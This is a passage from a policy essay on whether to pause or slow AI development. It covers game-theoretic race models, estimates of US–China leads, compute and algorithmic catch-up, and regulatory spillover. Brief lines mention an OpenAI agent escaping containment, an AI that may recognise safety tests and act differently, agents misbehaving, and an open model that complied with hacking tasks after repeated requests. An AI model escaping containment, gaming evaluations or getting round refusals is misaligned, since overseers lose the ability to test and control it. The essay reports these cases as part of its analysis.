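Bostrom takes this possibility seriously. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, then a "safety windfall" once researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. The fastest progress might last for weeks or months, followed by perhaps another year of fast progress, after which the easier problems would be solved. So he would move quickly towards AGI, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In some of his examples, the best choice is even to speed up the early stage to reach the windfall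 sooner.

These stages are assumptions, and the plan depends on keeping a very capable system contained while people study it. OpenAI's agent escaped even though it was much less capable than a superintelligence. If the system can do serious harm before its official launch, the windfall comes with some of the danger the pause was supposed to prevent.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the value of a short pause as the future danger that knowledge gained during it will remove, minus the danger people face while it lasts. In this model, a pause that produces no knowledge increases the total risk. A pause is also worth less if it comes after most of the danger has passed.

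The objection from safety research was stronger a few years ago. If Amodei is right that today's models give researchers plenty to study, a slowdown now might not reduce d by much at first, though the reduction would grow as researchers ran out of things to learn from those models. The objection hardly applies to a slow zone that limits only the use of AI.

Waiting can also help by revealing a danger, even if nobody yet knows how to remove it. Suppose a 20% risk means that one design in five is certain to fail, and developers don't know whether theirs is one of them. A perfect test could remove the whole risk of launching a bad design without making any design safer, because developers would use a design that passed and go back to work on one that failed.

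Bostrom adds much weaker tests to his model. They can often identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, testing improves the average outcome, because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Real tests may do worse if the AI recognises them.

### Deciding when to stop

A delay that makes sense this year may not make sense in ten years. As safety researchers solve the easier problems, d will probably fall, and the authority should stop waiting once another year of delay would achieve too little. It therefore needs to say in advance what evidence would end the delay.

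A temporary delay could become permanent without anybody choosing that. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. The people in charge might also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. A regulator that considers a new safety case at each step, as in Carlsmith's model, would at least have to decide each time whether to go ahead.

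Starting a pause too early also has risks. Bostrom warns that people who came to see a pause as pointless might refuse another one when they needed it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance very suddenly when the pause ended, leaving little time to adapt.

An authority can build the means to pause before it knows when to pause. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep society's options open. But if governments permanently kept the powers they gained through such efforts, preserving one option could close off another.

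Uncertainty alone is a good reason for slow zones in sectors where AI could do serious damage and would be hard to remove, as long as somebody is learning whether it is safe. It also supports delaying superintelligence for a few years if the risk is anywhere near 20% and safety research is making progress. The case for a delay of several decades is much weaker, and holds only if research keeps reducing the risk and people care a great deal about future generations. Uncertainty does not justify an indefinite ban that leaves nobody working on safety, unless the risk is so high that superintelligence would never be worth building.

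The imaginary authority could make the whole world wait, but a real country can't.

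## Whether restraint pays when a rival keeps going

A country deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival is guessing too. Game theorists study such problems by giving each side a few choices and putting a value on every combination. Their models show which assumptions make restraint sensible, but can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do. The models mostly concern the race to build AGI or superintelligence, not slow zones that limit only the use of AI.

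### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who say it is too risky for anyone to stop often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the original story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma with nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its rival if it gets them first. It gains 1 if it builds alone and loses 2 if only the rival builds. If both build, each loses 1. Each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, but both are better off if neither builds than if both do.

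In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. It is stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt rabbits, because in each case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

An agreement to slow down needs penalties if the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by cheating. Good inspections might be enough in a stag hunt, where each side wants to keep its word as long as it is sure the other is doing the same.

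Carlsmith argues that the AI race could easily be a stag hunt, and illustrates this with a race between two countries. If one country builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise that country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the order that follows is somewhere between those two orders.

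A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since getting there first means both a lower risk and a better world order. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If extinction counts as 0, a world led by one's own country as 1 and a world led by the rival as v, then rushing is worth 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, assuming the slower route leads to a world order valued halfway between the two. Holding back is therefore better whenever v is above about 0.11. So the game is a stag hunt unless one of the countries thinks a world led by its rival would be almost as bad as extinction.

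The LessWrong post reaches a similar result by comparing the race with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, building while a rival has paused is a mistake once the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that isn't building can't win. A commenter objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader would have a low k and might take the risk.

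Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see a problem of trust. The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control of the superintelligence.

This is encouraging for a treaty but not for a country acting alone. In both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, a country's best response to a rival that is certain to race is to race too. Carlsmith notes an exception when the country's own rush would add too much to the danger its rival is already creating.

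### When the danger cancels out

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each game applies. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first.

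The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game like the stag hunt if c is larger. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, this gain is 2. A danger that costs each country 1 would not stop them racing, while one that costs 5 would make joint restraint stable.

A bigger danger gives a country no more reason to hold back once its rival has accelerated. With the same numbers, accelerating too is worth 6 − c on average, and staying at the baseline is worth 4 − c. The harm, c, is the same either way, so accelerating is better by 2 however large c is. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew when both accelerated.

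They also let the countries choose again each round until someone builds AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This can keep both at the baseline if AGI is probably many rounds away and both do better in the meantime under joint caution than under joint acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish cheating. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

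### What racers know about each other

A rival that keeps going can still choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level, which represents how many precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

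Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. Suppose two teams think losing would be as bad as a disaster, and skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If neither team knows either team's skill, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill, and 42% if each knows both. With five teams, the corresponding risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

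A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. But if each team knows only its own skill, a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. Adding teams usually increases the danger because it makes close finishes more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Extra teams then make a skilled winner more likely, and skilled teams take more care.

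A runner-up has a reason to slow down even if the leader won't. In the model, when skill is public, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead over the second team, so the leader could be more careful if a close second dropped back. But if the leader slowed down, the race would become closer and the others might take more risks.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the highest score no longer guarantees victory. A race is "decisive" if a small advantage is likely to settle it. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to bring victory. In the model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. It is safer in less decisive ones, because a country that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

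Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States sped up instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might have been avoided if the Soviet Union had shown what it really had. That seems doubtful, because proof of a large Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans, but the Soviet Union had no such lead.

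A losing country can also run dangerous tests, so its precautions may matter as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes every country less careful. Each country's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they remove a smaller share of the total danger.

Being behind can itself encourage recklessness. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard will hold off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players in an experimental game to develop unsafely. Unsafe development had a higher payoff in every round. If all players always developed safely, each could expect a total of 59; if all always developed unsafely, each could expect 68 if nothing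 went wrong, but might lose everything. Joint safety was therefore better only if the risk of losing everything exceeded about 13%.

### A threshold for pausing alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control would have to be before a country should pause while its rival races, a question none of these models addresses directly. Two of the paper's authors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, have posts at the Future of Life Institute, so they are hardly neutral about a moratorium. But the algebra is easy to check, and much of it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pause alone.

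Two countries each decide once whether to race or pause. The result depends on five quantities:

- C is the cost of losing control, in units of a safe win. A safe win counts as 1 and a loss of control as −C.
- W is the winner's advantage. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- s is the chance that a racer's system is safe. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses has s = 1.
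- σ (sigma) is the uncertainty about who wins. When it is small, even a slight lead is nearly certain to bring victory.
- B is the boost from racing, (1 − s)/σ.

Let L be the chance that a country loses when both make the same choice. This is 50% for evenly matched countries and lower for a front-runner. A country whose rival has paused should pause too if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) · (1 − e⁻ᴮ) · L − 1.

If the rival is racing, it should pause only if

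C ≥ sW/(1 − s) · (eᴮ − 1) · L − 1.

The same formulas apply to the laggard, using its higher chance of losing. The table gives the smallest C at which a country should pause. A lead of 0.1 is two-thirds as valuable as the speed a country gains by racing.

| Position | W | σ | Pause beside a pausing rival | Pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
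| Behind by 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Level | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, pausing alone makes catastrophe only slightly less likely. If both countries race, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18%. The rival will probably win instead, using the same unsafe methods, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%.

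Pausing suits the front-runner better than the laggard, because the front-runner can pause and still have a good chance of winning. It also has some influence over what the laggard does. In the second and third rows, a front-runner with C above 4.3 should pause whatever the laggard does. A laggard with the same C should then pause too, because its C only needs to be above 2.8 when its rival pauses. In this range the front-runner can safely pause first, provided that the laggard believes the pause is real and fears losing control as much as the front-runner does.

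Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Safe Harmony. If C is between 2.8 and 4.3, each country should do whatever the other does. This is the stag hunt again, and they call it Trust. If C is below 2.8, both countries race, which they call Preemption.

A longer lead can produce a fourth outcome, Subversion. If the front-runner is ahead by 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner should pause and the laggard should race to overtake it. Restraint is still worthwhile for the front-runner, even though the rival takes advantage of it, because the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, while the front-runner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%.

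More uncertainty about who wins also strengthens the case for a pause. Doubling σ lowers the lone threshold for evenly matched countries from 8.9 to 2.2, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same effect using "decisiveness", which is the inverse of σ.

If the winner takes everything, a C of 8.9 means that the drop from losing safely to catastrophe is 8.9 times as large as the drop from winning to losing safely. On the scale applied to Carlsmith's example, where extinction is 0 and one's own victory is 1, the rival's safe victory would be worth about 0.9, so a country level with its rival should pause alone only if it thinks the rival's safe victory would be at least 90% as good as its own. For the country that is 0.1 ahead, the figure is 81%. Someone who thinks life under a dominant rival would be half as good has a C of 1, and should race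 against a racing rival in every row of the table where the winner takes all.

People who agree about the risk from AI may still disagree about pausing alone, because some fear the rival much more than others do.

### How far to trust these thresholds

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as technological uncertainty, including doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it affects only who wins. Uncertainty about what superintelligence will do enters through s and C. Countries might have no idea what it would do and still know who was going to build it. So the result that uncertainty favours a pause does not mean that countries should pause because they can't predict how superintelligence will behave.

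The parameter s determines both the risk of catastrophe from racing and the speed a racer gains by accepting that risk. If the risk is 50% instead of 15%, the lone threshold in the first row rises from 8.9 to about 73. The added danger should strengthen the case for pausing, but the formula also gives the racer an enormous head start. If racing is more dangerous than people thought but no faster, B stays at 1.5 and the threshold falls to about 0.7. The case for pausing alone depends heavily on how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety, which Roussel and colleagues do not estimate separately.

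Although the paper is about a moratorium, a country that pauses in this model can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. This describes a slower, careful developer better than a country that has closed its laboratories. A country that really stopped would have no chance of winning, and the rival's system would be just as dangerous as if both had raced. The cost of catastrophe would then cancel out, as in the RAND model, and no value of C would justify stopping.

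That changes if the loser of the race would go on to build superintelligence too, adding its own danger. With independent risks of 15% each, a country that stops cuts the total risk from about 28% to 15%. If the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, stopping completely is worthwhile once C reaches about 2.8. Roussel and colleagues leave out this second risk because their race ends as soon as somebody wins, but they list it as something to add. Adding it would be wrong if the first superintelligence could prevent a second, as the LessWrong post assumes.

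Their game has only two players, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. Both countries in the game also hold the same beliefs about the danger. A government that didn't believe in the danger, which is the case that worries Carlsmith, wouldn't want even an agreement for everyone to slow down. If the rival is such a government, only the threshold for pausing alone matters, not the lower thresholds for a joint pause.

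Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control is growing, though they accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. That is reasonable evidence of wider concern, but it doesn't show that any government fears losing control several times as much as it wants to win.

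### Slowing down from in front

A country or company can also slow down for a few months, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In the model, there is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what researchers know how to make safe. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

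In the simplest version, the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leader passes the safe limit. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Each step forward raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. The result depends on how the rate of disaster compares with these two figures:

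- If it is lower than both, each firm gains by racing, and they can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If it lies between them, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in a stag hunt.
- If it is higher than both, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing.

The last result is the clearest case of one side's restraint helping even when its rival is determined to keep going. It helps because the danger comes from the most capable system, which belongs to the leader. While the leader holds back, the follower is only reaching levels of capability that are already safe. The leader loses some of its lead, but nobody faces any risk in the meantime.

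Misjudging the rival may do little harm near the boundary. In one example where either racing or pacing is stable, a leader with a small head start slows down, hoping that the follower will do the same once it catches up. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the follower does slow down, both stay safe permanently.

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit. A firm that also cared about harm to others should slow down at a lower level of danger. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model, unlike real developers, know exactly where the safe limit is. A leader that misjudged the limit might pause too late, or hold back when there was no danger. In the model, safety research also progresses at the same rate however slowly the leader moves, which may be too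 optimistic if researchers need to study the newest systems.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies often have better models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a delay before rivals can see a firm's progress. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then build up a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, the understanding holds only if the delay is short enough. This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside the companies, who could report a new AI model before its release.

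The claim that knowing about a rival's progress can reduce the danger seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that such knowledge increases it. But the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use what they know only to decide how recklessly to race. When firms can respond, knowing about a rival's progress also lets them slow down when the rival does. An inspector could still cause the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe by revealing that two hostile rivals were nearly level, especially if neither intended to slow down.

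In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down alone is safe only until the follower catches up. If the follower then keeps racing, it becomes the new leader and the danger returns.

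## How soon those outside the zone overtake it

A country or company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, but only until its lead runs out. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own AI safe and still be first. He said the plan might prove futile, but he thought an even race would be worse, because Americans would have to fear both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them.

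If the rival keeps a steady pace, a leader six months ahead can stop for six months, or move at half the rival's speed for a year, before the rival catches up. If the leader stays slower than the rival after that, it will fall further and further behind.

A leader can lengthen its lead by speeding up first or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to hold China back with controls on chip exports, because speeding up uses up the time a developer needs to be careful. Carlsmith similarly notes that if everybody races to gain a lead they can use up later, nobody may end up with much of one.

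### How long today's leads are

Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how far ahead they are, because their best models may not be public. Outsiders usually estimate the lead by taking a follower's newest model and checking when the leader first released one as good.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for models that anyone can download. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the size of the lag depends partly on when it is measured. Several major open-weight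 models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

The gap can be wider for particular skills. The research group Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In May it had put the general gap at four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months this summer in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap has started to widen again.

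Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests in May 2026. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The secret tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

Recent estimates of America's lead over China are similar. In October, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and some test results suggest a smaller gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports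 that Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index in October, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

All these leads are much shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. He proposed spending a quarter of the lead on safety, which is only about six to ten weeks if the lead is six to nine months.

A company that slows down alone has even less time before it is overtaken than a country does. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes the American labs as taking turns in the lead, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all releasing major models in September or October. This is another reason to prefer a domestic regulator, which could let the labs slow down together and use up the country's lead rather than their own.

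For a zone that slows only the use of AI, the gap between open and closed models matters more than the gap between countries. A regulator can keep a company's product off the market, but people in the zone will probably be able to download something equally capable within a year. AISI points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied when testers repeated the request a few times. Open models can also be cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, although DeepSeek's completed less of the attack.

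### The advantage in chips

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate its power capacity from the cooling equipment on its roofs. From that, they worked out how many Huawei chips it probably held. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the true figure could easily be 50% lower or higher. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

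Two data centres can't show how much computing power each country has. Wang puts America's advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at about nine to one. The gap between the countries' main chip designers is larger, as Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had probably acquired about 50,000 chips of various kinds, and that some must have been smuggled or bought through companies in other countries.

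Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is in chips. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, so Parrack guesses that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could slow to just over half its top speed without losing any of its lead. Parrack also suggests that the United States could use twice as much computing power for research as China, let its lead grow, and put the rest toward safety and security.

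But if American labs were working almost twice as fast, their lead should have been growing. Instead, open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have stayed within several months of the frontier since 2024. The speed advantage may be too recent to show, because it depends partly on AI that can do research. Followers have probably also kept up by copying the leaders.

Parrack accepts that America has no real lead if China can close the gap overnight by copying models' outputs or stealing their parameters and research secrets. American labs are not on track to protect themselves from another government's spies, so Parrack counts time to improve security as a benefit of slowing down. China might also pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, which would make the nine-to-one ratio misleading.

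The foreign policy scholar Hal Brands titled an article *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, but he too wants the United States to make sure that China shows restraint in return.

### How better algorithms close the gap

A rival with few chips can still catch up with a leader that has stopped, because better algorithms let it do more with each chip. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If it halves every h months, and the rival has a fraction f of the leader's computing power, the rival catches up after

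h × log₂(1/f) months.

A rival with 10% of the leader's computing power has to wait about 2.2 years (3.3 halvings), and one with 1% has to wait about 4.4 years (6.6 halvings).

Other estimates are similar. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year, which means a halving every seven and a half months. In 2025 Amodei thought the cost of a given level of AI was falling roughly fourfold a year, or halving every six months, though costs also fall when chips get cheaper. The table includes both ends of Ho and colleagues' range.

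| Time for the computing needed to halve | Rival with 10% catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (fast end of the range) | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 months (Amodei's cost estimate) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months (slow end of the range) | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

These times are probably too long, because they assume that the rival never gets more chips. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the rival's capacity grew that fast and the leader's best model stayed the same, a rival starting with 10% would catch up in about one year instead of 2.2, and a rival starting with 1% in about two years. Export controls are meant to stop China's capacity from growing so quickly.

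If Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one is right, a leading Chinese lab is also closer than 10%. By the same method, it would catch up with a paused American lab in about 14 months through better algorithms alone, or in about seven months if its computing power also grew at the global rate. The seven-month figure is close to Sullivan's and Wang's estimates of the lead, though that may be partly luck, since all the inputs are rough.

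AI that helps with research could shorten all these times. If it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a rival with 10% of the leader's computing power would need only 1.1 years, even without more chips. METR thought Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so this is plausible for a company with some of the world's best models. To get the same help, a rival would need similar models, which it may be able to download a few months later, and chips to run them. The need for chips favours the country with more of them, unless it has stopped using them for research.

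### When there is less to copy

A slowdown at the frontier could also slow the followers. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on making AI more capable and they have less computing power for experiments. Followers would also have fewer new models to learn from through methods such as distillation, a common technique in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers.

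Events in 2026 offered a rough test of this. American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers then released little of note for more than two months. According to 佘, some people concluded that China's progress had depended on copying. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looked likely to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on a leading index. 佘 sees this as a clear counterexample, and reports Moonshot's statement that the previous Kimi model improved because of an original design.

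This is not very strong evidence either way. Moonshot has an interest in denying that it copies, and a model launched in October could have learned from answers collected before the defences improved. The quiet months may also have been unrelated to distillation.

佘 points out that distillation can help a developer catch up but can't put it ahead. A follower that relied on copying would draw level with a paused leader and then slow down, while one with good researchers of its own would keep advancing. The leader would need to know which kind of rival it faced to judge how far a pause would set it back.

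How soon followers overtake the leader also depends on what it does with its existing models. If it stops training new models but keeps selling its best ones, followers can keep learning from them. Restricting access would leave followers less to copy, but the leader would lose sales.

### Two models that companies held back

In April 2026, some organisations got early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Most customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

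AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare, and Anthropic gave some of them an earlier start by restricting its model. AISI ranked the model's jump in hacking ability among the largest it had seen since it began testing, so an early start was worth having. It is less clear how much the defenders gained, because finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it.

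A fix also protects people only once they have installed it. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Two months of preparation are worth much less if fixes take three months to reach users.

Anthropic does not seem to have lost its position because of the restriction. In December its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had the highest score in Raschka's comparison. But Anthropic could keep developing new models throughout, so this is little evidence of how a real pause in research would affect a company's position.

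OpenAI went a little further in August, when it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz reports. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the delay can't have lasted more than about two months. That is enough time to test safeguards and warn defenders, but not to do much research into controlling more capable AI, which is what supporters of using up a lead on safety work most want the time for.

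According to Parrack, OpenAI has also lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. Nobody has yet shown that working more steadily would prevent some of these setbacks, but if it did, a careful company that slowed down briefly might lose much less time than the length of the delay suggests.

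### When a slowdown stops paying

An illustration with invented numbers can weigh the safety that a delay buys against the ground it gives a rival.

Suppose a country slows its developers for a year. Its rival carries on, so the slowdown delays superintelligence by only half a year. The country's own system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival's would have a 60% chance. Safety research lowers both risks by 2 percentage points a year, assuming both sides receive the results and use them. The background loss is the 0.75% of people who die each year.

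The half-year delay lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. The background loss over the same period is 0.375%, but it matters only in the roughly half of cases where superintelligence would have gone well, so it offsets about 0.19 points of that reduction. The net gain is about 0.81 points.

The rival's system is 10 percentage points riskier, so each percentage point that the slowdown adds to the rival's chance of being first adds 0.1 points to the overall risk. The slowdown no longer reduces the overall risk once it raises that chance by about 8 percentage points, for example from 20% to 28%.

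The result does not depend much on the starting risk. If the country's own system had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's had a 20% chance, the limit would be 6.6 points instead of 8. Other assumptions matter more:

- If the rival ignored the safety research and already had an even chance of being first, the limit would fall to about 3 points.
- If a safe victory for the rival were only half as good as one's own, the limit would also be less than 3 points.
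- If the year's slowdown delayed superintelligence by only one month, the limit would be about 1.4 points.

The last case is realistic, given Lifland's estimates for the measures Amodei proposed. A slowdown that achieves so little is worth having only if it barely sets the zone back in the race.

Today's leads make it hard to stay within any of these limits for a whole year. If the leader is six months ahead and stops completely for a year, the rival catches up after six months. Superintelligence comes about six months late, as in the illustration, but the rival finishes the year six months ahead. If superintelligence were close, that would surely raise the rival's chance of being first by more than 8 points, even if no companies or researchers moved abroad. A stop of a month or two would leave the leader in front, but with a shorter lead and less room for mistakes.

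A leader that slowed down too much and fell behind might be able to recover. If its advantage in chips still let it do research 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it could make up a six-month deficit in about seven months. It would need to have kept its chips and researchers, and the rival would have to be more than seven months away from superintelligence.

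## Whether rules spread to other places or drive work away

A country that slows its AI companies can catch up later only if its researchers and chips are still there. Strict rules might drive them abroad. But rules can also slow or change AI in places where the regulator has no power. Both have happened with earlier technologies, sometimes under the same rule.

### How rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two forms. In the de facto form, companies that change a product for Europe also sell the changed product elsewhere. In the de jure form, other governments copy the law.

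The de facto form depends on whether each company stays in Europe and, if it does, whether it sells the European version elsewhere. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year in Europe and $800 million elsewhere, and complying with a European rule costs it $50 million a year. It will comply, because leaving Europe would cost more. If complying cost $250 million, it would leave. Now suppose it stays, and a separate version for the rest of the world costs $30 million a year to maintain. If selling the European version there would lose it only $10 million of business, the company will sell that version everywhere. If it would lose $100 million, the company will keep two versions.

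Rules spread best from a large market that international companies don't want to lose. Siegmann and Anderljung add that it helps if customers will keep buying a product that has become slightly worse or more expensive, and if the regulator is competent enough to write workable rules. Making separate versions of a product for different markets costs most when a rule affects an early stage of development, because the company then has to build and maintain two systems.

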